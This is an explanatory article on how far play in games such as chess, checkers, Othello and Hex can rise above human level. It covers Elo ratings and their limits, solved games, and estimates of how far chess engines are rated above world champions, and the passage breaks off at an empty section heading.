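# Skill ceilings above human level in games and prediction

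## How skill, perfect play and headroom are measured

Computer programs now play chess, Go and poker better than any person, which raises the questions of how much further play could improve and whether the improvement would matter. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. A *skill ceiling* is the level above which more skill no longer improves results. Neither can be determined from victories over champions, because a program could win by the same score whether its play was close to the best possible or far from it.

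In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". He divides the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). Checking a claim like his requires measuring headroom task by task, and games are the easiest place to start because their rules define what counts as doing well.

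### Perfect play

Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and most adults can learn in an afternoon to get at least a draw against anybody. They have then reached *perfect play*, which means never making a move that worsens the result a position would have if both sides made no mistakes. Further study cannot improve their results against a competent opponent. A supercomputer would also only draw, so the headroom is zero.

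Two perfect players can get different results against a weak opponent. In tic-tac-toe, opening in a corner leaves the opponent only one safe reply out of eight, the centre, while opening in the centre leaves four, the corners. Both openings are perfect because both guarantee at least a draw with correct play, but against an opponent who moves at random, the corner opening leads to a forced win far more often.

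Mathematicians and programmers have proved what perfect play leads to in a handful of larger games, but not in chess or Go. The standard measure of skill in those two games is the Elo rating, which compares players with each other.

### The Elo formula

An Elo rating is a number fitted to a player's results so that the difference between two players predicts their average score. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the stronger player's expected score is

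E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equally rated players have D = 0 and an expected score of 0.5 each. At a gap of 400 points, the higher-rated player's expected score is 10/11, or about 0.91. At 800 points the exponent is −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99. The formula gives only the average score, so 0.99 over a hundred games could mean 99 wins and a loss, or 98 wins and two draws.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings respond. With K = 10, the value for established top players, an 800-point favourite gains 0.1 points for a win and drops 9.9 for a loss.

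Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains the Elo formula with a model in which each player's performance in a game is a random value from a hump-shaped curve that peaks at the player's rating, and the higher value wins. With the right choice of curve, the model gives the Elo formula exactly. A 2,500-rated player would then perform between 2,229 and 3,049 about 95% of the time. Berg calls the model restrictive because every player's curve has the same width, and he thinks stronger players may well vary less. The curve also has no upper end, and nothing in the formula corresponds to perfect play, so a rating alone cannot show how close a player is to it.

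### What a rating leaves out

Ratings measure skill relative to a pool of players. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all predicted results unchanged. The regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), describe the scale as "an arbitrary one". A chess rating of 3,500 therefore places a program above the other players in its pool but does not measure how far it is from perfect play.

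Where perfect play is known, ratings can be measured from it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players race to connect their own sides of the board. The program MoHex plays perfectly at those sizes, so Jones set its rating to zero, and every other player's rating directly measured its headroom, the distance below perfect play. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 points until the ratings levelled off at zero, where the best networks broke even with MoHex. Jones also found that the distance from random to perfect play grows by about 500 points with each step up in board size, and he notes that this distance depends on the game, not the networks. Chess has no program known to play perfectly, so headroom in chess cannot be measured this way.

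The formula also measures strength on a single scale, so if A is 100 points better than B and B is 100 points better than C, A has to be 200 points better than C. This fails for rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one other and loses to the third. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) showed in *On the Limitations of Elo* that it can fail even without such a loop. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player because A is the favourite against both opponents. But over one game against each opponent, A expects 1.10 points and B expects 1.40, so when all three meet equally often, Elo ranks B first and wrongly makes B the favourite against A.

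*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever players' strengths do not add up along one line, the ratings they settle at depend on who plays whom. The proof considers players who meet only along a chain. For example, suppose there is a loop in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each three times in four. Odds of three to one correspond to 191 points, so if A and C never meet, A settles 382 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would score 0.90 against C. A would actually score 0.25. If all three meet equally often, they all get the same rating. A claim that a program is a certain number of points above the human champion can therefore be wrong if the two never play and the number comes from a chain of intermediate opponents.

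*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points to violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess, the game Elo designed his system for. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that noughts and crosses contains a loop of at least 47 strategies, each of which beats the next, and that Go contains one of at least 2^1000. Most of these strategies are weak. The paper hypothesizes that loops are widest among middling strategies and narrow toward the strongest and weakest play, like a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted rock-paper-scissors loops in games from online chess servers and found the same shape. If this holds generally, a single rating scale is a decent approximation for the best players, who are the ones that matter for measuring headroom. But it is still a hypothesis that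 its proponents checked on particular games, and it describes strategies as a whole, so one strong program with a peculiar weakness could still lose to a far weaker one.

### Why very large gaps are hard to measure

If a program wins all 100 games against a champion, a rating gap of 600 points or less is unlikely, but the result sets no upper limit on the gap. Ignoring draws, a player who is 600 points stronger would win every game less than 5% of the time. The chance is 37% with an 800-point advantage and 73% with a 1,000-point advantage, so the result hardly distinguishes between those two. Under FIDE's regulations, the rating difference for a perfect score is "necessarily indeterminate", and the conversion table shows 800 as a notional figure. The same table, which follows a slightly different curve from the formula above and rounds to two decimals, gives an expected score of 1.0 for every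 gap over 735.

There is little real data on rating gaps this large. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) gives figures from Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician who advises FIDE. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 played only 199 games against opponents rated below 2000, all with gaps above 600 points, and scored 192 points, or 96.5%. The Elo formula predicts 192.9 points for a gap of 600 and 196.4 for a gap of 750. Widening the gap by 150 rating points therefore raises the predicted score by only 3.5 points over 199 games, and a few unexpected results could produce a difference that size.

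The data cannot settle how to count large rating gaps, so FIDE's rules are a matter of convention. FIDE used to count any gap over 400 points as 400. In Sonas's example, a grandmaster who scores a typical 12.5 out of 13 against amateurs gains 5 rating points with this cap and loses 5 without it. In October 2025 FIDE removed the cap for players rated 2650 and above, roughly 70 people. For rapid and blitz chess, FIDE's *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024) instead excludes games with a gap of 600 points or more from ratings if one of the players is above 2600.

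The formula also errs in opposite directions for humans and chess engines (programs that play chess). Berg checked it against about 2.1 million games between humans rated 2000 or higher and found that underdogs do somewhat better than predicted. In nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900, underdogs did worse than predicted. The errors are small for most pairings but grow with the rating gap. They are one more reason to be wary of treating the difference between a human rating and an engine rating as a measurement.

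### Three kinds of ceiling

When a player's results stop improving, there are three quite different things that might have happened.

- **No better play exists.** An adult who never loses at noughts and crosses cannot get any better at holding the draw, because there is nothing left to learn.
- **Better play exists but earns no better result.** A chess engine that finds stronger moves than its rival still gets half a point if the rival never makes a losing mistake.
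- **Better play exists and would earn more, but the test cannot detect it.** Two engines with expected scores of 0.990 and 0.997 against the same grandmaster can easily both win 100 games out of 100.

Measured skill can level off for three reasons, which people often confuse and which have different remedies. If the test is too weak, one can play more games or find stronger opponents. If games keep ending in draws, one can change the starting position or give the stronger side a handicap. If play is already perfect, the only remedy is a harder game. Jones's Hex networks reached perfect play, and he could be fairly sure of that only because he had a perfect opponent, MoHex, to test them against. Without it, the same flat curve might have meant that the networks had stopped learning.

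### Perfect play and exploitative play

Perfect play protects a player against the best possible opponent, but it doesn't necessarily win the most against weaker ones. In rock-paper-scissors it means choosing each option at random a third of the time. No opponent can beat this *equilibrium play* on average, but it doesn't beat anyone on average either, even an opponent who always plays rock. *Exploitative play* targets a particular opponent's weaknesses. Against constant rock it plays paper every time, which leaves it open to scissors. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much the best possible counter-strategy would win against it. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two programming contests from the early 2000s whose organiser, Darse Billings, told entrants that some opponents would be deliberately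 poor. One of these chose scissors 60% of the time and the other two options 20% each. Constant rock wins 60% of throws against it and loses 20%, an average gain of 0.4 per throw, while equilibrium play gains nothing. The winner of the second contest, Greenberg, predicted its opponents' moves from their past ones. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) points out that averages over a field of opponents can hide a weakness, because an agent can beat most of a population and still be very exploitable by one member of it. "The best player" can therefore mean either the one that nobody can beat on average or the one that wins the most against the field.

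### Pure skill, chance and hidden information

In chess, Go and Hex, both players see everything and nothing is random. Each position has one true result under perfect play, so whether a move is a mistake doesn't depend on what the opponent does next, and a perfect player never loses from a position that is not already lost. In backgammon, a perfect player will sometimes lose to a beginner who rolls well, so perfect play means only the best average result. Chance also limits rating differences. If the best possible player of some dice game beat a beginner in 75% of single games, the two would be 191 Elo points apart, and no extra skill could widen the gap. Hidden cards add a separate difficulty, because a poker player who always bets the same way with the same hand reveals that hand. Good play therefore has to mix actions at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the standard is equilibrium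 play instead of perfect play in the chess sense. Forecasting is more like dice games than chess, since even the best possible forecaster with the given information will still make some errors.

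## Solved games, where perfect play is known

A game is *solved* when someone has proved its result under perfect play. Researchers can check a player's moves in a solved game against the correct ones, so these games are the best place to see how close people and programs come to the skill ceiling.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) distinguishes three levels of solving. A game is *ultra-weakly* solved when the result is known but a strategy for getting it is not. Hex, for example, is a win for the first player on every board size, because it cannot end in a draw and an extra piece never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then win by following that strategy, which is a contradiction. Nobody knows the winning moves on large boards. A game is *weakly* solved when there is also a strategy that gets the result from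 the starting position, as in Go-Moku (five in a row). It is *strongly* solved when the result is known for every position that can come up, as in Awari, a game of the mancala family. All three definitions assume that both players can see the full state of the game. The nearest equivalent in poker is two-player limit hold'em, which researchers have solved only approximately.

### Searching from both ends

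Backward search starts from positions where the game is already over and works towards the opening. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Once the program can label no more positions as won or lost, the remaining ones are draws.

Forward search starts from the opening and can skip most positions. To prove that Black can at least draw, a program has to consider every move White could make, but only one good reply to each. In the best case, this cuts the number of positions to search from b^d to roughly b^(d/2), where b is the number of legal moves and d the number of moves ahead. With 10 legal moves and 20 moves to go, that is about 10^10 positions instead of 10^20. The method, called *alpha-beta search*, gets near the best case only if the program tries the best move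 first, so people who solve games put a lot of effort into guessing which move that is. Proving that the game is a draw also requires the same argument for White. The proof is complete when every line the search has to follow ends in a position with a known result.

### Checkers

Checkers, or draughts on an 8×8 board, has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta computed the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. The group also searched forward from the starting position. Captures are compulsory, so pieces come off the board quickly and the search soon reached positions with known results. It examined about 10^14 positions, one in five million of the total, and showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

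The work on solving checkers began in 1989 and ended in 2007. Computing the database for up to eight pieces took seven years, and in 1996 the group stopped because the rest was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, recomputing the database took a month. To decide what to prove in the forward search, they used estimated scores from their program Chinook, which played very well but not perfectly. They first treated every score above some threshold as a certain win and built a proof on that assumption, then kept raising the threshold until no assumptions remained. They needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

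A computation that ran for so long could contain mistakes, so Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency and compared the main lines with published human analysis. In that comparison, they found errors only in the human analysis. They also argue that a wrong value 40 moves deep would almost never change the result for the starting position. By design, the proof shows how never to lose, but it may not show how to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake.

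### Marion Tinsley, a human near the ceiling

Chinook's great opponent was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who had been the undisputed world champion since 1955, according to Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992). In the obituary *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) counts seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of Tinsley's life. Two of them came against Chinook in 1992, which leaves five before that. The 2007 paper gives three losses for 1950 to 1991, so the counts differ slightly, but both are very small.

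Tinsley and Chinook played three matches:

| Year | Tinsley wins | Chinook wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 1992 | 4 | 2 | 33 |
| 1994 (Tinsley withdrew ill) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Tinsley scored 52.5% over the 59 games, an edge of about 18 Elo points. His one win in 1990 shows how much Chinook still had to improve. Just after Schaeffer played the program's tenth move, Tinsley told him he would regret it. Chinook had searched twenty moves ahead and rated the move as good for itself, but it would have had to search sixty moves ahead to find the flaw.

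Because checkers is a draw with perfect play, Tinsley must have made at least one real mistake in each game he lost. He lost 2 of his 59 games against Chinook. If he had lost to a perfect opponent at that rate and drawn the rest, he would have scored 48.3%, about 12 Elo points below perfect. This probably understates the gap. The Chinook of 1992 and 1994 wasn't perfect and must have failed to exploit some of his errors (according to the University of Alberta's account of the 1994 match, it came close to winning the second game). Schaeffer also writes that most of Tinsley's human opponents played for a draw, which gave him few chances to go wrong. Still, it's hard to infer a large gap in results from these numbers.

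Good checkers players can draw almost at will. The Independent, reporting on the 1992 match between Marion Tinsley and the program Chinook, described checkers with a free choice of opening as "effectively dead" at the top level, because players with good memories knew enough forced draws to avoid losing. The organisers therefore picked each opening by ballot from 142 variations, some of them very hard to defend. Even so, 33 of the 39 games were draws. Don Lafferty replaced Tinsley in 1994, and he and Chinook won one game each and drew 18, according to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* page. Schaeffer's group says that by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human.

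### Othello

Othello has about 10^28 possible positions, twenty million times as many as checkers. Takizawa (2023) reported in *Othello is Solved* that it is also a draw with perfect play. Each move adds a disc and discs are never removed, so a game lasts at most 60 moves, and a fast program can search late positions to the end of the game instead of looking up their results. Takizawa used Edax, a strong Othello program, to do this for positions with 36 empty squares.

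He first listed all 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares, counting mirror images once, and had Edax estimate the result of each. From these he picked 2,587 positions such that, if their estimates were right, the starting position had to be a draw. To check each estimate, he looked ahead to positions with 36 empty squares, chose the ones that mattered and solved them exactly. Whenever an exact result contradicted an estimate, he replaced the estimate and chose again. In total he solved about 1.5 billion positions and searched about 1.5 × 10^18. At the speed he reports for Edax, this would take a single 3 GHz processor core over 1,300 years. The estimates for all 2,587 positions turned out to be correct.

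The Othello proof has been checked much less than the checkers proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2023) noted within two weeks that nobody had independently verified or refereed it, and this was still the case when Takuto Yamana, a student and Othello programmer, wrote *Let's Settle "Othello Is Solved" in Black and White* (2024), an explainer in Japanese. Nobody seems to have published a full re-run or a refutation since. The most specific doubt came from John Kominek in *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a thread on a forum for chess programmers. He worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax had left in shortcuts that could overlook a good move. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it. He explained that the change affects only the shallow preliminary searches and that the final search to the end of the game works as before. His answer settles that doubt,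 but he didn't repeat the computation. Takizawa concedes that hardware faults are possible, though most of the work ran on error-correcting memory. He has published the code and the raw results so that others can recompute any part.

Yamana writes that Othello players were already nearly certain that perfect play ends in a draw. He doubts that the proof will change how people play, since nobody could memorise the best moves.

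Takizawa also says that his result only just meets the standard for a weak solution, because his program still needs a lot of computing to choose a move in some positions. Like the checkers proof, his solution doesn't guarantee that a program will punish a blunder. He has since proposed a stricter standard in *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024). A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise when at least one player plays perfectly, so a program that uses it never misses a win the opponent allows. He reached this standard for 6×6 Othello. When he tried to list every reachable position, as a strong solution requires, he ran out of storage after 4 × 10^12 of them.

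### Chess endings

Chess as a whole is unsolved, but backward search has solved its endings with up to seven pieces, kings included. *Endgame tablebases* store the result and the best moves for every such position. Researchers can use these positions to test an engine that plays without access to the tablebases.

In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Leela's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the suggestions, one simulated line after another, before the engine moves. The test used all the positions in the main three- and four-piece endings where a mistake was possible. A mistake was any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counted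 as correct. They tested two versions of the network, a weak one that had barely begun its training and the best one available in May 2021.

Added up over the six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million positions, the mistakes come to:

| Version | Network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

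Training alone cut the network's error rate by a factor of about 43. Adding search to the strong network cut it by another factor of 67, to one mistake in about 29,000 positions. With search, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endings.

The mistakes that remain after search occur in positions where the win or loss is many moves away. In one position, two moves won and a third only drew, and Leela chose the drawing move. It needed about 12,000 simulations to choose a different move, far more than the main tests' maximum of 1,600.

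An engine far stronger than any human still isn't perfect with four pieces on the board, though it is very close. Its error rates here don't measure how much it could still improve at chess as a whole, because the test covers only the simplest endings and gives every legal position equal weight, including many that no sensible game would reach. Haque and colleagues also tested no human players, so the results don't show how far a grandmaster is from perfect play in the same positions.

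### Hex and other small games

On small Hex boards, Jones's experiments cover the whole game and not just its ending. For his best networks' climb towards perfect play, at a rating of zero, he fitted the line

rating = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the length of the board's side. Setting the rating to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play, and each extra row multiplies it by 10^(430/510), or about 7. On the 9×9 board, Jones reached near-perfect play in about three hours on one graphics card. If the line continued, 11×11 would take about 49 times as much compute. But Jones had no perfect opponent on boards larger than 9×9 to check this against.

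Compute can also be used to search during the game. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training let a network keep the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search, until it hardly searched at all.

Jones offers a toy model for why ratings grow this way. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then wins two games out of three, close to what he saw in Hex. In this model the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' compute, so a tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 400 rating points, somewhat less than the 500 he measured. He says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

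*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports the same kind of relationship in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, both with training compute and with network size. It describes the relationship as a power law. If a player's strength is a number γ such that A beats B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), then γ grows as a fixed power of compute. For Hex, Jones's 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute correspond to a power of 1.25.

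### What carries over to chess and Go

Expert judgement may carry over to unsolved games. In checkers and Othello, top players expected a draw long before anyone proved it. In Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the game researcher van den Herik explained that a draw was likely because so many games at the highest level end in one. The same reasoning points to a draw in chess. But two correct predictions are weak evidence, and solved games aren't a random sample. Schaeffer's group noted that every game solved before checkers either had few positions or had good moves that were fairly easy to find. People are also most likely to get near the ceiling in such games, so Tinsley's record in checkers is poor evidence that a chess champion is equally close.

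Chess seems a long way from being solved. It has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and Schaeffer's group expected it to stay unsolved for a long time unless some new technology appeared. Takizawa thinks chess might be the next big game to be solved, but that this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. The checkers and Othello proofs each searched roughly N^(2/3) positions in a game with N positions. As a crude estimate, a chess proof that followed this pattern would search between 10^27 and 10^33 positions, at least several hundred million times as many as the Othello proof.

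The line Jones fitted to the Hex results climbs at the same rate until it reaches perfect play, then goes flat. A program's steady gains with more compute therefore don't indicate whether it has 100 rating points left to gain or 1,000, and any estimate of the rating of perfect chess play needs other evidence.

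## How far chess engines are rated above world champions

On 11 May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, resigned the last game of a six-game match against Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. Persuasion's *our deep blue moment* describes the shock among commentators who had thought only humans could play top-level chess. Kasparov was rated 2795 at the time, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5, which corresponds to an advantage of 58 Elo points. A draw in the last game would have tied the match.

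The last serious matches on even terms came in the mid-2000s. In 2005 Hydra, a computer with purpose-built chess chips, beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5.5 to 0.5, which corresponds to a rating gap of 417 points. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, by 4 to 2, a gap of 120 points. Kramnik lost one of those games by overlooking a mate in one move, and if he had drawn it the gap would have been 58 points. Six games are too few to measure a difference in strength precisely.

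### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) defines the human range as 800 points, a beginner's rating, to 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak in May 2014. The first complete chess program, from around 1957, needed eight minutes a move and may have played at about 800. That figure comes from a chart with no stated source, and AI Impacts warns that its early data are weak. There is better evidence for when programs passed the top of the range. In 2006, after about 49 years of crossing it, they did so when Rybka reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), above both the human record of the time and Carlsen's later one.

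The later part of chess programs' improvement is better documented. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks the best program on the SSDF list each year, starting with a chess computer rated 1631 in 1984, and shows programs passing human level by 2005. Programs therefore took about two decades to go from slightly above an average player's level to the world champion's.

Engines have now stayed above the champion for another two decades. The SSDF's top rating rose by 656 points between 2006 and July 2020, or 47 a year. In rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, the best engine on a single processor rose from 2921 in 2006 to 3506 in 2021, or 39 a year. Progress was uneven, with a gain of 87 points in 2008 and none in 2009. If engine points and human points were worth the same, the engines' gain since passing the champion would be about as large as the gap between a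 2200-rated player and Carlsen.

### Today's ratings

Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, is the usual benchmark. Version 19 came out on 5 September 2026 and, according to its release notes, gained up to 44 points over version 18. It is too new to have a settled rating, so the figures below are for earlier versions.

The volunteer group Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL, 2026) bases its blitz list on almost two million games. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the group's newest list for Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish versions at short, long and very long time controls. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports that Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) was the first program rated above 3600 on the Swedish list.

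| List | Date | Time per player | Engine | Rating | Above 2882 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF | May 2023 | tournament speed | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3610 | 728 |
| Computer Chess Index | March 2026 | very long | Stockfish 18 | 3665 | 783 |
| CCRL blitz | May 2026 | 2 minutes + 1 second a move | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 910 |
| Banks, Fischer random | September 2026 | 40 moves in 2 minutes | Stockfish 18 | 4093 | 1,211 |

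Estimates of the rating gap between engines and Carlsen range from 728 to 1,211 points. The difference hardly matters for the result of a match, since by the Elo formula Carlsen would score about 1.5 points in 100 games at the smallest gap and about 0.1 at the largest. But a range of almost 500 points is very wide for an estimate of how much better engines play.

Even the order of the top engines depends on who runs the test. On the Fischer random list, the engine Reckless is rated 8 points above Stockfish 18. But in the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which starts games from openings the organisers choose, newer versions of both engines played and Stockfish won 59 to 41, a lead of 63 rating points.

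### Why the subtraction is unsafe

The zero point of a rating list is arbitrary. Banks's post also includes a list for Chess324, another variant with shuffled pieces, where Stockfish 18 is rated 3829 instead of its 4093 in Fischer random. Sixteen engine versions appear on both lists, and 15 of them are rated 264 to 286 points higher in Fischer random. The distances between engines are therefore mostly similar on the two lists, but the whole scale is shifted. The change of variant could explain part of the shift, but a different choice of zero explains it more simply. Subtracting 2882 from either rating gives a gap that depends on that choice.

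Very few games also link human ratings to engine ratings. The SSDF used games against humans to calibrate its list in 2000. Engines have gained many hundreds of points since then, almost entirely in games against other engines, so a current engine's rating is connected to human ratings only through a long chain of opponents. Any error in the calibration carries into every later rating, and each link in the chain can add more. Berg found that the Elo formula also errs in opposite directions for humans and engines, so a 400-point gap between two engines means something different from a 400-point gap between two people. He estimates that a 2400-rated player with the white pieces would score against Carlsen as if rated 2573.

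The ratings also come from games with different time limits and hardware. Carlsen earned his 2882 in games that give each player hours. CCRL's blitz games last a few minutes on hardware equivalent to a fast home computer of 2013, and Stockfish 17.1 used eight processors. Engines play better with more time, yet CCRL's slower list, with 40 moves in 15 minutes, rates Stockfish at only about 3650. When every engine on a list gets more time, they draw more often and their ratings bunch together. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* notes that engines' relative strength at one time control doesn't strictly carry over to another, and Banks strongly advises readers to consult several lists.

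The people who run a list can also restart or recalibrate it, as one of CCRL's testers recently did with the Chess324 list. Changes to a list don't always shift its ratings much. Rybka 4.1 on four processors had 3202 points in CCRL's blitz list of March 2013, reproduced in *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4* (2013), and 3212 in May 2026, although the group had changed its reference computer and time control in between. The best engine's rating rose from 3320 to 3792 over the same period, so most of that rise is real improvement. But even a stable scale can be too high or too low relative to human ratings.

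### Other ways to join the two scales

Another way to estimate the gap is to add engines' later rating gains to their lead in the old matches. Deep Fritz's 120-point lead over Kramnik plus the 585 points that the best single-processor engine gained between 2006 and 2021 gives about 700. This is close to the smallest gap in the table, but the agreement is weak evidence because the 120-point figure comes from six games and Deep Fritz wasn't the best engine of 2006.

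The computer scientist Kenneth Regan and others rate players by their moves instead of their results. A strong engine assigns a value to every legal move in a position, and a statistical model relates how much worse a move is than the best one to how often players of a given rating choose it. The model can then estimate a rating from anyone's games, whoever the opponents were, so it can compare champions who never met. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a simpler method in 2006, comparing world champions by the average value they lost per move.

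It is much harder to rate today's engines this way. The model is fitted to human games, and no human has a rating above 2882, so a rating of 3600 is an extrapolation. Suppose 2400-rated players lost 0.10 pawns per move on average and 2800-rated players lost 0.06. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 3400. Any player who always agreed with the judging engine would get that rating, including the judging engine itself, even if its moves were bad. The judging engine therefore has to be clearly stronger than the player it evaluates, and no engine is clearly stronger than today's best.

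According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, has observed that a player's practical strength depends mainly on the quality of the *worst* moves, and less on the best or average ones. Averages of move quality can therefore mislead, because two players who lose the same amount per move could have quite different results if one makes many small inaccuracies and the other a few blunders. Handicap games are a more direct way to compare humans and engines, because they bring the score between them back into the range where the Elo formula works.

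### Where the strength comes from

The number of positions a chess engine examines grows exponentially with the depth of its search. If each extra *ply* (a move by one side) multiplies the work by b, each doubling of thinking time adds log 2 / log b plies. rebel13.nl, a site by a chess programmer, reports that Stockfish 14 searched 28.6 plies deep on average on one processor core and 37.1 on twenty. Twenty cores can examine at most twenty times as many positions, so each further ply multiplied the work by at most about 1.4. A typical chess position has more than 30 legal moves, and Stockfish keeps this factor low only by skipping or barely examining most of them.

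The engine estimates who stands better at the end of each line it searches. Stockfish used hand-written rules for this until version 12, in September 2020, which added a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. On the Computer Chess Index, version 12 is 168 points above version 11 at the short time control and 90 above it at the very long one. Version 11 had gained only 29 and 47 points over version 10. Version 12 also included other changes, so the network may not account for the whole gain. The network in Stockfish 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network.

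Faster hardware, like extra time, lets an engine calculate more before each move. The best program on the SSDF list ran at 4 MHz in 1984 and at 1,200 MHz in 2005, an increase of about eight doublings. In rebel13.nl's tests, engines rated around 2700 to 2800 gain about 90 to 125 points from each doubling of speed. At that rate, the increase in clock speed alone would have added 700 to 1,000 points, most of the gap between a rating of 1631 and the world champion's. The estimate is crude, because programs of the 1980s may have gained more or less from extra speed, and processors also came to do more work per clock tick.

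Better software can also substitute for thinking time. According to its release notes, Stockfish 17 needs at most a sixth of the time version 14 takes to analyse games at about the same quality. Six times as much thinking time is 2.6 doublings, which would add roughly 40 to 100 rating points at the rates rebel13.nl measured for version 14. The Computer Chess Index rates version 17 between 61 and 113 points above version 14, depending on the time control, which is consistent with that estimate.

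Stockfish's developers report larger gains than the index does. They claim up to 46 points for version 17 over 16 and up to 46 more for version 18, or as much as 92 in total, while the index shows gains of 38, 20 and 44 at its three time controls. These figures don't conflict, because "up to" refers to the most favourable test, but adding up the gains in release notes would exaggerate how fast engines are improving.

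### What a doubling of thinking time gains

In October 2021 rebel13.nl published matches in which engines played against copies of themselves that had twice as much time. Eleven engines took part, at speeds from one to sixteen seconds a move, and the whole study took 35,750 games. Five of the engines show the pattern:

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 → 2 s | 2 → 4 s | 4 → 8 s | 8 → 16 s | Total |
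|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 | +471 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | +112 | +98 | +87 | +64 | +361 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 | +297 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | +52 | +43 | +35 | +24 | +154 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 | +112 |

The gain from extra thinking time shrinks as engines get stronger. Fruit gains four times as many points as Stockfish 14 from sixteen times as much time. For the three engines in the middle, the gain also shrinks with every doubling. Fruit's gain per doubling hardly changes, and Stockfish 14's last two figures are too noisy to show much. The 16-second version of Stockfish 14 played only about 250 games against each of its slower copies, so chance can move a result by 15 points or so. These gains also come from engines playing copies of themselves, and the site calls the resulting ratings "imaginary".

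In chess, the gains from more thinking time start to shrink long before they stop. Jones's Hex networks improved steadily, but that was with more training rather than more thinking time.

Stockfish 11's gains shrink by about 15% per doubling. If each gain is a fixed fraction r of the previous gain g, all further doublings together add g × r / (1 − r). With r = 0.85, another 306 points would remain after the last measured gain of 54. With r = 0.80 the remainder would be 216 points, and with r = 0.90 it would be 486. Four noisy measurements are not enough to distinguish between these values, and the fraction may not stay fixed.

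The gains may be shrinking because the engines are running out of mistakes to correct, or because they are still improving in ways that rarely change the result, since 89% of the games between the 8-second and 16-second versions of Stockfish 14 were draws. The Computer Chess Index also shows smaller gaps between versions at longer time controls, which either explanation would produce. Stockfish 18 leads version 11 by 395 points at the short time control and by 225 at the very long one. These leads would be the same even if the index set a different zero point for each time control.

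The site concludes that there is still plenty of room for improvement, because engines near 3550 "can still lose". Its tests support this for fast games, where Stockfish 14 at one second a move scored only 33% against itself at sixteen seconds. They don't show how much room is left at two minutes a move, which is about seven doublings of thinking time beyond one second, because the matches stop after four.

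## Draws as the limit on winning at chess

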